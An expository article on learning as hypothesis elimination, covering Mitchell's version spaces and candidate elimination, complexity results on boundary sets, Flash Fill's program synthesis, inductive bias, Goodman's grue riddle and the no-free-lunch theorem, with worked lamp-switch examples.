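# Generalisation as hypothesis elimination: version spaces and the hypotheses consistent with the data

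## What does it mean to learn by eliminating hypotheses?

In machine learning, a program generalises when it gives correct answers on examples it wasn't trained on. One of the oldest accounts of how it can do this treats learning as elimination. The program starts with a fixed set of candidate rules and discards every rule that gets a training example wrong. It then uses the remaining rules, which all fit the data, to judge new cases. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this account in the 1970s for programs that learn symbolic rules, and called the set of remaining rules the version space. The account also covers neural networks if each setting of a network's weights counts as a candidate rule. Researchers have returned to it to study why networks that could fit almost any data still do well on new data.

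### A lamp with three switches

A lamp is controlled by a panel with three switches, A, B and C. Some of the switches are live and the others are dummies. The lamp lights exactly when every live switch is on. A learner sees a few settings of the panel and whether the lamp was lit for each, and has to work out which switches are live.

Each of the three switches is either live or a dummy, so there are eight possible rules for when the lamp lights. It might light always (if all three switches are dummies), when A is on, when B is on, when C is on, when A and B are both on, when A and C are, when B and C are, or only when all three are on. Suppose the true rule is "A and B". The table shows the eight rules over four examples.

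| Example | Switches on | Lamp | Rules struck out | Version space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | all eight rules |
| 1 | A, B | lit | C; A and C; B and C; A and B and C | always; A; B; A and B |
| 2 | none | dark | always | A; B; A and B |
| 3 | C | dark | none | A; B; A and B |
| 4 | A, C | dark | A | B; A and B |

Example 1 eliminates the four rules that require C, because the lamp lit with C off. Example 2 eliminates "always". Example 3 eliminates nothing, since the remaining rules all give "dark" for a panel with only C on. Example 4 eliminates "A", because A was on and the lamp stayed dark. The two rules left differ only when B is on and A is off, and no example has had that setting.

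In the standard vocabulary, a setting of the switches is an *instance*, and "lit" or "dark" is its *label*. A training example is an instance with its label. The actual wiring, "A and B", is the *target rule*. The eight rules under consideration make up the *hypothesis class*, which the designer fixes before any data arrive. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight settings of the panel, so the class leaves out nearly all of them. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it gives the right label to every training example, and the *version space* is the set of all consistent hypotheses in the class.

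*Training error* is the fraction of training examples that a hypothesis gets wrong. After four examples, "A" has a training error of 1/4 and "always" has one of 3/4, but elimination removes both because it rejects any hypothesis with a training error above zero.

*Generalisation error* is the probability that a hypothesis mislabels a new example, so it is defined only relative to a distribution over examples. In the usual set-up, which *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) states, the training examples are *independent random examples*, meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another. The new example is drawn from that distribution too. If all eight settings of the panel are equally likely, "B" is wrong on two of them (B on, A off, C either way), so its generalisation error is 1/4, although its training error is 0.

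A *prior* is a probability distribution over the hypotheses that we fix before seeing the data. If each switch has an even chance of being live, each of the eight rules has a prior probability of 1/8. The prior probability of a set of hypotheses is its *volume*. Here the volume of the version space falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 3/8, stays there for one example, and then falls to 1/4. Eliminating hypotheses doesn't require a prior. We need one to say what most consistent hypotheses are like, because "most" has to mean most by some measure.

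Adding an example can only shrink the version space or leave it unchanged. A hypothesis that fits five examples also fits the first four, so the version space for the larger dataset lies inside the one for the smaller dataset. The order of the examples does not affect the final version space. An eliminated hypothesis is never restored, which is harmless as long as every label is correct.

### Where the idea came from

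The first use was in chemistry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses, and a chemist who knows how a family of molecules tends to break can predict the spectrum of a new member. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) described Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program that was meant to find such regularities by reasoning from data to plausible generalisations and then organising those into a theory. In a recorded lecture, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell (2026) explains that each of the program's rules described a pattern of connected atoms inside a molecule and specified which bonds in that pattern were likely to break. Bruce Buchanan adds in the recording that the group had fewer than a dozen spectra for one small class of steroids, but still produced a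 set of rules that a refereed chemistry journal published.

Mitchell was Buchanan's doctoral student and built a thesis on the same data. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed that a learning program keep track of every rule that still fits the examples, and delete rules as new examples contradict them. This procedure finds all the consistent rules without backtracking. A program that instead keeps one hypothesis and patches it whenever an example contradicts it may have to go back and try another branch if an early guess was bad. In the lecture, Mitchell highlights that a program using version spaces can also detect when it has finished, because only one rule is left. A program with a single hypothesis can't detect this, because it keeps no record of which other rules fit.

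The simplest procedure, used in the table above, is to list every hypothesis and cross off the ones that fail. Mitchell's 1997 textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* calls this List-Then-Eliminate and applies the same idea to a slightly larger problem, predicting from the weather whether a friend will enjoy a water sport. Six attributes give 96 possible kinds of day and 973 distinct "and" rules. Four examples eliminate all but six of the rules. Most hypothesis classes of practical interest are infinite or far too large to list, and Mitchell's algorithm instead stored only the most general and most specific of the consistent rules.

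Tom Dietterich, who attended the first machine learning workshop in 1980, recalls in Mitchell's lecture that researchers at the time believed each problem had a right answer, a particular logical expression. Their programs would often return some other expression that was just as accurate on the training data. Dietterich says this tended to work pretty well, but the field had no settled idea of a separate test set, and so no routine way to measure how well. By the standard of that time, "B" is the wrong answer to the lamp problem, whereas later researchers would treat it as a hypothesis with an error of 1/4, which might or might not be good enough.

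### The worst, the typical and the chosen hypothesis

When we measure generalisation by error on new examples, we can ask three different questions about the consistent hypotheses. We can ask how large the error is for the worst hypothesis in the version space, for a typical one, or for the one a given algorithm picks. People often confuse these questions, and the answers can differ greatly.

In the lamp problem, the worst rule consistent with the four examples is "B", with an error of 1/4. A natural measure of the typical case is the average error of a rule drawn from the version space in proportion to its prior probability. If each switch is equally likely to be live or dead, the two remaining rules have equal weight and the average error is 1/8. If instead the makers of such panels leave nine switches in ten live, "A and B" has a prior probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and "B" has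 one of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the average error falls to 0.025, while the worst-case error is still 1/4. The error of the chosen rule depends on how the program chooses. A program that returns the consistent rule with the most conditions makes no mistakes, while one that returns the shortest is wrong a quarter of the time. If the true rule had been "B", the four examples would have had the same labels as they do now, and the program that returns the shortest rule would have made no mistakes.

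On real data, the gap in accuracy between the worst classifier in the version space and a typical one can be nearly as large as possible. In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) used linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of an image's 784 pixel values and answers according to its sign. The researchers drew 10,000 classifiers at random from the version space for 350 training images and tried each on 5,000 test images. Nearly all of them got at least 95% right.

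They then looked for a consistent classifier that generalises badly. They added deliberately misleading examples to the 350 images and trained a classifier to fit the whole enlarged set. By the shrinking property, any classifier that fits this set also fits the original 350 images, so the result belonged to the original version space. Its accuracy on test images was close to 0%. Someone drawing classifiers at random would almost never find it, but a guarantee that covers every consistent classifier must cover this one too, so the accuracy guaranteed here can't be much above 0%.

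Which classifiers count as "typical" depends on the distribution they are drawn from. Theisen and colleagues drew theirs from a uniform distribution over directions in weight space. They expect other reasonable distributions to lead to much the same conclusions, because a set with zero volume under theirs would also have zero volume under the others. That inference seems hasty, since the bad classifiers have a tiny volume rather than zero volume, and a different prior can give a tiny set a lot of weight. The result is strong evidence about one natural prior on an easy task. On a harder task, telling shirts from trousers, only about 60% of the consistent classifiers reached 95% accuracy, though nearly all reached 92%.

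Generalisation also depends on which of the consistent hypotheses an algorithm picks. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) proves that for certain hypothesis classes, including some neural networks, there are two simple and efficient training algorithms that both reach zero training error on every data set. One learns under essentially any distribution of data, while the other fails in the worst possible sense. These algorithms are constructions for the proof, and nobody would train a network the second way, but they rule out any general argument that a hypothesis will generalise because it fits the data.

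Ordinary training can find a network that is much better than the typical one in the version space. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated the test accuracy at which networks that fit the training data are most plentiful, and compared it with the accuracy reached by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. For their base network, with 30 training images of the ten digits, the typical accuracy was 28.5% and the trained network reached 55.9%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%. Good results from a trained network therefore don't show that most networks in its version space are good.

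More data also affects the three quantities differently. The worst error can never rise when an example arrives, because the new version space is a subset of the old one. The average error can rise. For instance, three equally weighted consistent hypotheses with errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 have an average error of 0.2, and an example that eliminates only the middle one raises the average to 0.25. The error of the chosen hypothesis can also rise if the example eliminates that hypothesis and the algorithm moves to a worse one.

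### The assumptions of the clean case

The theory is at its simplest under four assumptions:

- every label is correct;
- the problem is *realisable*, meaning that the target rule is in the hypothesis class;
- the training examples are independent random draws, and include examples of both labels;
- test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

The lamp problem does not strictly meet the third of these, since a random draw would probably not have produced such convenient examples. Mitchell's chapter gives correct labels and a realisable target as the two conditions for the version space to converge towards the target rule. The section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* also restricts the problem to a single yes/no label and to hypotheses that give definite answers instead of probabilities.

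Elimination relies on the assumption that every example is labelled correctly. Suppose someone writes down "dark" by mistake for example 1, when A and B were on and the lamp was lit. The learner immediately eliminates the true rule. The other three examples, all correct, then leave "B and C" and "A and B and C". Both are wrong, but the learner has no sign of the error, because a version space with two rules in it looks normal. Enough further examples would eventually empty the version space, which would show that something is wrong.

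An unrealisable target can also empty the version space. If the lamp lights when either A or B is on, no "and" rule describes it. Three examples are enough to rule out every hypothesis: the lamp is lit with only A on, lit with only B on, and dark with everything off. The learner can't tell from an empty version space whether a label was wrong or the class was too small.

The rule "always" fits every example in which the lamp is lit, so a learner can eliminate it only by seeing an example in which the lamp is dark.

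The assumption about test inputs is easier to overlook. Suppose that during training whoever works the panel always turns on A before B, so that B is never on alone or with only C. Then "B" and "A and B" agree on every setting that comes up, so the generalisation error of "B" is 0 by definition, however many examples arrive. If somebody else then works the panel and turns on B first, "B" gives the wrong answer whenever B is on and A is off.

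## How can a program keep track of every consistent hypothesis?

Crossing rules off a list works for three switches, but a panel with forty switches has 2⁴⁰ possible "and" rules, about a trillion, which is too many for a program to sensibly test each one against every example. Mitchell avoided this by storing only the edges of the version space, which is possible because some rules are stricter than others.

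The rule "A and B" is stricter than "A", because "A" predicts a lit lamp whenever "A and B" does. In general, a hypothesis h is *more specific* than a hypothesis g if g predicts yes on every instance where h does, and on at least one more. In that case, g is *more general* than h. This ordering doesn't depend on the labels, so a program can work it out before it receives any data. Many pairs of rules have no order. For example, neither "A" nor "B" is more general than the other, because only "A" predicts a lit lamp when just A is on, and only "B" does when just B is on.

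Two sets of hypotheses bound the version space. *S* contains the consistent hypotheses for which no other consistent hypothesis is more specific, and *G* contains those for which none is more general. After the third lamp example, the version space contained "A", "B" and "A and B", so *S* was {A and B} and *G* was {A, B}. The fourth example removed "A", which left *S* unchanged and reduced *G* to {B}.

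Every hypothesis between the two sets is consistent. A hypothesis h is between them if it is at least as general as some member s of S and at least as specific as some member g of G. Since s is consistent, it classifies every positive example as positive, and h classifies as positive everything that s does. Since g is consistent, it classifies every negative example as negative, and h classifies as negative everything that g does. So h classifies every example correctly.

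Conversely, every consistent hypothesis lies between the two sets. If a consistent hypothesis isn't in G, some other consistent hypothesis is more general than it, and if that one isn't in G either, we can repeat the step. In a finite class, this process must end at a member of G. Moving to more specific hypotheses in the same way leads to a member of S. In an infinite class, the process may never end. Suppose the hypotheses have the form "yes if the temperature is at least t", and 5 degrees is a negative example. Any t above 5 is consistent, but there is no smallest such t, so there is no most general consistent hypothesis. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* therefore states the theorem only for cases in which S and G are well defined.

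The saving can be enormous. On the forty-switch panel, a single example with every switch on and the lamp lit is consistent with all trillion rules. S then contains only the rule requiring all forty switches, G contains only "always", and these two rules represent the whole version space.

### Candidate elimination

Mitchell's algorithm for updating S and G is called *candidate elimination*. At the start, S contains the most specific hypothesis in the class and G contains the most general, so every hypothesis lies between them. For the three-switch lamp, S starts as {A and B and C} and G as {always}.

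A positive example can show that a member of S is too strict. The algorithm first deletes any member of G that doesn't match the example. It then replaces each member of S that doesn't match with its *minimal generalisations*, versions loosened just enough to match the example. It keeps a generalisation only if some member of G is at least as general, then drops any member of S that is more general than another member of S. In the first lamp example, A and B were on, C was off and the lamp was lit. "A and B and C" predicts a dark lamp, so the algorithm drops the requirement that C be on. S becomes {A and B}, and G stays at {always}.

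A negative example reverses the roles of S and G. The algorithm deletes any member of S that matches the example and tightens each member of G that matches it until it no longer does. In the second lamp example, everything was off and the lamp was dark, so "always" is wrong. Its minimal tightenings are "A", "B" and "C". The algorithm discards "C" because it is not more general than "A and B", the only member of S, and G becomes {A, B}.

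That last check rules out "C" without looking at the first example again. "C" is wrong because the lamp lit with C off, and S already records this, since every rule at least as general as a member of S matches all the positive examples so far. G summarises the negative examples in the same way, so the algorithm can discard each example after processing it.

Example 3 changes nothing. In example 4, A and C were on and the lamp was dark, so the algorithm has to tighten "A". The only tightening that gives the right answer and stays above S is "A and B". The algorithm drops this hypothesis because it is more specific than "B", which is still in G. G is now {B}.

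Suppose somebody now turns on B alone. If the lamp is dark, the algorithm tightens "B" to "A and B", and if the lamp is lit, it loosens "A and B" to "B". Either way, S and G now contain the same single rule, so the program can detect that one hypothesis is left without needing to know how many it started with. If S and G become empty instead, no hypothesis in the class fits the examples.

### Pairs of shapes

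The lamp is an easy case because S never has more than one member. Mitchell's 1982 article, which set out the method in full, uses an example in which S can split into several members. Each instance is a pair of shapes, and each shape has a size, a colour and a form. A hypothesis describes two shapes and leaves some of these features open, as in "a red triangle and a large shape". A pair fits the hypothesis if one shape matches one description and the other shape matches the other, in either order.

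| Example | Label | S afterwards | G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| large red triangle, small blue circle | yes | a large red triangle and a small blue circle | any two shapes |
| large blue circle, small red triangle | yes | a large shape and a small shape; a red triangle and a blue circle | any two shapes |
| large blue triangle, small blue triangle | no | a red triangle and a blue circle | a red shape and any shape; a circle and any shape |

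After the first example, S contains an exact description of the pair. The second example can be matched with that description in two ways. Matching the shapes by size leaves only "a large shape and a small shape", because the colours and forms differ. Matching them by form leaves "a red triangle and a blue circle", because the sizes differ. Neither result is more general than the other, so S has to keep both.

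The third pair contains a large shape and a small one, which eliminates the first member of S. "Any two shapes" also fits the pair, so it has to be made more specific. Requiring a red shape or requiring a circle would exclude the pair, but requiring a large shape, a small shape, a blue shape or a triangle would not, since the pair has all of these. Both useful requirements are more general than the remaining member of S, so both go into G. Twelve hypotheses now fit the data, of which the program stores three. The twelve are those that keep red, circle or both from the remaining member of S, and they may also keep blue, triangle or both.

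### How the cost compares with other searches

Mitchell compared candidate elimination with two older strategies on running time and storage. One of these, *depth-first search*, patches a single hypothesis. After the second pair of shapes it has to pick one of the two candidates, and if it picks "a large shape and a small shape", the third pair forces it to go back. It also has to keep the old examples so that it can check each new hypothesis against them.

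*Breadth-first search* from the specific end keeps all of S, so it never has to backtrack. It can discard positive examples after using them, because loosening a hypothesis never excludes a positive example it already covered. But loosening can let in a negative example, so the program has to store the negative examples.

| Strategy | What the program stores | Old examples it checks again |
|---|---|---|
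| Depth-first | one hypothesis and all examples | positive and negative |
| Breadth-first, from specific to general | S and the negative examples | negative |
| Candidate elimination | S and G | none |

With p positive and q negative examples, both older strategies can need on the order of p × q checks, because they may have to test each of p revisions against q stored examples. Candidate elimination processes each example once, so its running time grows in proportion to p + q if S and G stay below some fixed size.

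For each example, the program may have to compare members of S with members of G, and members of each set with one another, so large boundary sets make every step slow.

The order of the examples affects how large the sets get, but not the final answer. Mooney's *Inductive Classification* gives two runs over the same four examples, which describe objects by size, colour and shape. Both runs end with the single rule "red and circle". In the run that starts with a positive example, G never has more than two members. In the run that takes both negative examples first, G grows to six members and then nine before the positive examples shrink it, because S is still at its starting point and can't yet rule out any of the tightenings. Taking a positive example first is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the sets stay small.

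### When G becomes too large to store

On the forty-switch panel, the first example has every switch on and the lamp lit. The next twenty examples are negative. In each, the lamp is dark and only one pair of switches is off, starting with switches 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on through the pairs.

Each dark lamp shows that at least one switch in its pair is live. A consistent rule must therefore require at least one switch from every pair, and the most general consistent rules require exactly one. There are two choices for each of twenty pairs, so G has 2²⁰ members, a little over a million, after only 21 examples. With n switches and n/2 negative examples, G has 2^(n/2) members. S still has one member, the rule that requires all forty switches. The full version space allows three choices per pair (either switch or both), so it contains about 3.5 billion rules. G is much smaller than that,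 but it is no longer a compact summary of the examples.

David Haussler proved in 1988 that G can grow exponentially in this way. In *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, Haussler (1989) points out that for "and" rules over a single object, a program can still find a consistent hypothesis easily. It computes S from the positive examples, then makes a second pass to check whether S covers any negative example. If S does, no "and" rule fits the data, because every other "and" rule that covers the positive examples is more general than S and covers the same negative example.

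This suggests keeping S and dropping G. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, proposed storing S and a plain list of the negative examples. For objects described by features whose values form a hierarchy (a square is a polygon, a polygon is a shape), the running time then grows at most polynomially with the amount of data. On the forty-switch panel, twenty stored examples replace a million rules. To test whether a rule is in the version space, the program checks that the rule is at least as general as S and predicts a dark lamp for all twenty examples.

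The program can still detect when only one hypothesis is left. It takes the rule in S, drops one requirement, and checks whether the loosened rule wrongly covers a negative example. If this happens for every requirement, no hypothesis more general than the rule in S is consistent, so that rule is the only one left. On the forty-switch panel, the first check shows that more than one hypothesis is left. After the program drops switch 1, the rule still requires switch 2, so it still predicts a dark lamp when both are off.

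A negative example that breaks exactly one of the requirements in S is called a *near miss*, and the test checks whether every requirement has one. Smith and Rosenbloom (1990), in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing*, built a polynomial-time algorithm on the same principle. They proved that for hierarchical features, if a set of examples singles out one hypothesis, its positive examples and near misses are enough to do so on their own. Each of the twenty negative examples on the panel breaks two requirements, so none is a near miss.

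Finding the shortest consistent rule can be harder than finding any consistent rule. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, shows that finding the consistent "and" rule with the fewest requirements is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Each requirement rules out some of the negative examples, and the shortest rule is the smallest collection of requirements that together rule out all of them. This is the classic problem of covering a set with as few subsets as possible. As a practical substitute, Haussler uses a greedy method that at each step adds the requirement that rules out the most remaining negative examples. If the shortest rule has k requirements and there are m negative examples, the greedy rule has at most about k ln m + 1 requirements.

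### When even one consistent hypothesis is hard to find

Scenes with several objects raise a more basic difficulty than the size of G. If scenes can contain any number of objects, even deciding whether a scene fits a description is NP-complete, because the program has to find which object in the scene matches which object in the description. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one whose solutions are quick to check.) Fixing a small maximum number of objects removes this difficulty, and Mitchell's example used only two.

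Haussler proved that deciding whether any consistent hypothesis exists is NP-complete, even if every scene has exactly two objects, every feature is either true or false, and the descriptions mention no relations between the objects. The proof translates *satisfiability*, a standard hard problem, into a set of training examples. In satisfiability, we get a list of clauses such as "x or not-y" and have to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

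For each variable x, the translation creates two features, one standing for "x" and one for "not-x". The training examples then force any consistent hypothesis to spell out a solution:

- Two positive examples, one with both objects having every feature and one with a full object and an empty one, ensure that the hypothesis only demands that features be present, and only in one object.
- For each variable, a positive example has one object lacking only "x" and another lacking only "not-x". No single object has both features, so the hypothesis can't demand both.
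- For each clause, a negative example has two objects that lack exactly the features named in the clause. To exclude it, the hypothesis must demand at least one of those features.

If we read "demands x" as "x is true", a consistent hypothesis exists exactly when the clauses have a solution. A program that could always find a consistent hypothesis quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

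Haussler also uses the construction to show how large S and G can grow in Mitchell's algorithm. Suppose there are n variables, each with a trivial clause, "x or not-x". Every choice of true and false is a solution, so 2n + 2 examples leave a version space of 2ⁿ hypotheses. None is more general than another, so S and G each contain the whole version space, and storing only these two sets saves nothing. With twenty variables, the program must store about a million hypotheses in each set after 42 examples.

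This is a worst-case result, which means that unless P = NP, no method is fast on every set of examples. Haussler notes that several heuristic methods for such scenes seemed to work well in applications, though someone could probably construct examples on which they would fail.

In *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004) argue that attention to the size of S and G had obscured the real question, which is whether a program can efficiently decide if any hypothesis in the class fits a given set of examples. They show that a program can reason efficiently with a version space if and only if it can do this. For example, a program can add a new instance to the data with the label yes and check whether any hypothesis still fits. If none does, every hypothesis consistent with the original data answers no on that instance.

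If a new setting of the forty-switch panel has only switches 1 and 3 off, labelling it "lit" loosens S to a rule that requires the other thirty-eight switches. This rule still predicts a dark lamp on all twenty negative examples, so at least one consistent rule predicts a lit lamp for the new setting. If switch 2 is also off, the loosened rule requires neither switch of the first pair and wrongly predicts a lit lamp on the first negative example. All 3.5 billion consistent rules therefore predict a dark lamp for that setting, which the program can establish by checking only the twenty negative examples.

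Hirsh and colleagues' result makes version spaces usable for classes where boundary sets didn't help much. One such class is half-spaces, the yes/no regions of linear classifiers like the ones that distinguished 0s from 1s. Infinitely many half-spaces may fit the data, but linear programming can find one or show that none exists.

### Storing billions of programs

A different way to save space has been useful in *program synthesis*, where software writes a short program from examples of what it should do. The generality ordering is not much help here because it compares rules by which inputs they accept, and a program that edits text doesn't accept or reject its input. To deal with this, Tessa Lau and colleagues at the University of Washington introduced *version-space algebra* around 2000, which builds large version spaces out of small ones. They used it in SMARTedit, a text editor that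 learned repetitive edits from a user's demonstrations.

Software can save space when the parts of a hypothesis vary independently. Suppose an edit consists of moving the cursor and then deleting some text, and the user's demonstration fits 100 descriptions of the move and 50 of the deletion. Any move can go with any deletion, so there are 5,000 consistent programs. The software stores only the two lists, 150 items in all, and a note that it can combine them freely.

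Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft applied the idea to spreadsheets in 2011, in work that led to the Flash Fill feature in Excel. A user types the desired output for a row or two, and the software fills in the rest of the column. If the input is "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "A.Lovelace", a program might produce the last eight characters as fixed text, as the second word of the input, or as everything after the space, or it might assemble them from shorter pieces. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to cut the ten characters of the output into pieces, and each piece has several possible sources.

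Gulwani's data structure is a graph with a node at each of the eleven positions before, between and after the characters. An arrow from one node to a later one stands for the piece of text between them and carries a list of expressions that could produce it. Any path from the first node to the last, with one expression chosen from each arrow along it, is a consistent program. If each of the 55 arrows carried ten expressions, the graph would hold 550 expressions and represent 10 × 11⁹ programs, about 24 billion.

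A second row, in which "Alan Turing" becomes "A.Turing", gives a second graph. The software intersects the two graphs by pairing their nodes and keeping only the expressions that work for both rows. This eliminates the fixed text "Lovelace" but keeps "the second word". The initial is still ambiguous because both names start with A, and only a name like "Grace Hopper" would eliminate the program that always types an A. The pairing can multiply the size of the graph with each new row, so the method suits tasks where a few examples are enough. Many programs usually remain after those examples, and Flash Fill chooses which one to run using a ranking that favours simpler programs.

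## Why is consistency with the data not enough to make predictions?

Flash Fill has to fill every cell, but a learner that may leave some cases unanswered can use Mitchell's more cautious rule. The rule classifies a new instance as positive if every hypothesis in the version space classifies it as positive, as negative if none of them does, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

After the four lamp examples, the version space contained "B" and "A and B", and four of the panel's eight settings were still unseen. Both rules predict a dark lamp when only A is on and a lit lamp when all three switches are on, so the learner can predict the result for those two settings. The rules disagree on the other two settings, which have B on and A off, so the learner can't make a prediction for them. A program that stores S and G can apply Mitchell's rule without listing the version space. If the instance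 matches every member of S, all the consistent hypotheses classify it as positive, because each is at least as general as some member of S. If it matches no member of G, they all classify it as negative.

If every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer for a new instance, that answer must be correct, provided the training labels are correct and the target rule is in the hypothesis class. Correct labels are the ones the target gives, so the target is consistent with every training example. Since it is also in the class, it is in the version space and gives the same answer as the other hypotheses there.

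The proof doesn't use probability, and it holds for any set of examples, however small and however chosen. But it requires the target to be in the class, and the class of "and" rules leaves out nearly all the ways a lamp could behave. We can guarantee that the class contains the target by including every possible labelling.

### A class that contains every labelling

Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, credits Mitchell with the first clear statement in machine learning, in 1980, of why this remedy fails. The argument runs as follows:

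1. The hypothesis class contains every possible way to label the instances.
2. The learner has no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another except that some contradict the training examples.
3. Take any instance x outside the training data and any consistent hypothesis h. Let h′ be the labelling that gives the opposite answer on x and agrees with h everywhere else. The class contains h′, because it contains every labelling. And h′ is consistent, because it differs from h only on x, which is not a training example.
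4. Flipping the answer on x turns h into h′ and h′ back into h, so it sorts the whole version space into pairs. Each pair has one yes and one no. Exactly half of the version space therefore answers yes on x.
5. The learner has no basis for either answer.

Suppose a panel has two switches and a lamp, and the lamp is lit with both switches on and dark with both off. Of the sixteen possible ways to label the four switch settings as lit or dark, four fit these examples.

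| Labelling | Only A on | Only B on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | dark | dark |
| A | lit | dark |
| B | dark | lit |
| A or B | lit | lit |

When only A is on, "A and B" differs from "A" only in its answer for that setting, and so does "B" from "A or B". When only B is on, the pairs that differ this way are "A and B" with "B", and "A" with "A or B". One rule in each pair predicts "lit" and the other predicts "dark", so in both settings two rules predict "lit" and two predict "dark".

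More examples don't help the learner predict the labels of settings it hasn't seen. On the three-switch panel, each new labelled setting halves the number of labellings consistent with the data, from 256 to 128 and so on, but two labellings remain after seven settings, and they disagree about the eighth. The learner can only repeat the labels it has seen, as a lookup table would.

### What a restricted class gains

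Suppose instead that instances have five yes/no features and the class contains only "and" rules. A rule may require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ = 243 rules. (The lamp rules had only two options per switch because they could not require a switch to be off.) There are 32 possible instances and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) ways to label them, so the class contains about one in every 18 million labellings.

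With so few rules, two examples can settle the labels of many other instances. If two positive examples differ on two features, any "and" rule that fits both must ignore those features, so it also labels as positive the other two instances that share the remaining three features. If the two examples differ on all five features, the only rule that fits ignores every feature and labels all thirty unseen instances as positive. If the class contained every possible labelling, the same two examples would leave about a billion labellings, and for each unseen instance half of them would say positive and half negative.

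Those thirty answers depend on the assumption that the target is an "and" rule. If the true rule were "the first two features match", two opposite examples could both be positive, and the learner would be wrong on sixteen of the thirty.

Other restrictions have the same kind of drawback. Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, used counting arguments to bound how many target rules any algorithm can reliably learn from a given number of examples. The three-switch panel gives a simple illustration. Five chosen settings can be labelled in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so a program that always gives the same output for the same data can return at most 32 different rules after seeing them. For at least 224 of the 256 possible targets, its rule will be wrong for at least one setting. Dietterich also tested three algorithms, including the standard method for training neural networks, on targets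 with three yes/no features, and all three did very badly across the full range of targets.

### Excluding hypotheses and weighting them

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* defines a learner's inductive bias as the smallest set of assumptions that, together with the data, logically imply its predictions. A lookup table needs no assumptions, since it answers only for examples it has stored. The unanimity rule needs only the assumption that the target is in the class. A learner that always uses the most specific consistent rule also needs the assumption that an instance is negative unless the data and the class together force it to be positive. On the four unseen lamp settings, the lookup table gives no answers, the unanimity rule gives two and the most specific rule gives four. Its two extra answers are right only because the true rule is "A and B" rather than "B".

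Inductive bias comes in two forms, which Dietterich's *Machine Learning* calls *restricted hypothesis space bias* and *preference bias*. A restriction excludes some hypotheses before any data are seen, while a preference keeps them all but ranks them, for example by putting shorter rules first. A prior is a preference that gives each hypothesis a numerical weight.

A preference for some hypotheses over others can produce predictions even when the class contains every labelling. Mitchell's pairing shows that half of the consistent hypotheses label an unseen instance positive, counting each hypothesis once. But if the paired hypotheses h and h′ have different weights, the hypotheses that label the instance positive need not have half of the total weight.

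A learner could start with all 256 labellings of the three-switch panel and divide half of the prior equally among the eight "and" rules, giving each 1/16. If the other 248 labellings share the other half equally, each gets 1/496, so one "and" rule weighs as much as 31 of the others. The four lamp examples leave sixteen labellings, which are "B", "A and B" and fourteen that are not "and" rules. With only A on, eight of the sixteen predict a lit lamp and eight a dark one. Both "and" rules predict dark, so in units of 1/496 the weight for dark is 31 + 31 + 6 = 68, against 8 for lit. The learner can therefore predict "dark" with a probability of 68/76, or 89%. With only B on, "B" predicts lit and "A and B" predicts dark, so the weights tie at 38 each.

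This learner gives up the certainty of the unanimity rule, but an unexpected target can't empty its version space. Once the examples have eliminated every "and" rule, though, the remaining labellings all have equal weight, so the learner is again evenly split on any setting it has not seen. A prior that favoured short descriptions throughout the class, instead of favouring eight rules over all the rest, could still make predictions. Theorists can also prove error bounds for weighted classes. A neural network large enough to fit any labelling must rely on preferences that come from its architecture and training.

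This leaves open which preference to adopt. Buntine complained in 1990 that researchers had found useful biases by experiment but had no theory of what made a bias good. Preferring simple rules helps only if some simple rule is close to the truth. Buntine compared a badly chosen search for simplicity to looking for lost keys under a lamp post because the light is better there.

### Green and grue

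The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found a similar problem in ordinary reasoning from experience. A thing is *grue* if it is green and first observed before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses contradict each other about emeralds first observed after that date. "Grue" is built like h′ in Mitchell's argument, except that it flips the answer on all the unseen cases instead of one.

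Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it only because we start from a language with "green" and "blue". Call a thing *bleen* if it is blue and observed before the date, or green and not observed by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise". A preference for short descriptions has the same problem, since a rule can be short in one language and long in another. Goodman proposed favouring words that people have often used in past predictions, which is a preference bias based on history.

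The riddle requires weaker assumptions than Mitchell's argument. One consistent rival is enough to show that fitting the evidence can't be the whole reason for expecting green emeralds. Mitchell gets an exact tie only if every rival is in the class and every hypothesis counts equally.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's argument concerns a learner with no preferences. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a result that covers learners with any preferences at all, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Its simplest version makes three assumptions:

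- there are finitely many instances, and the target fixes the label of each one as yes or no;
- error means the fraction of instances outside the training set that the learner gets wrong;
- every possible target counts equally in the average.

Under these assumptions, every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly 1/2.

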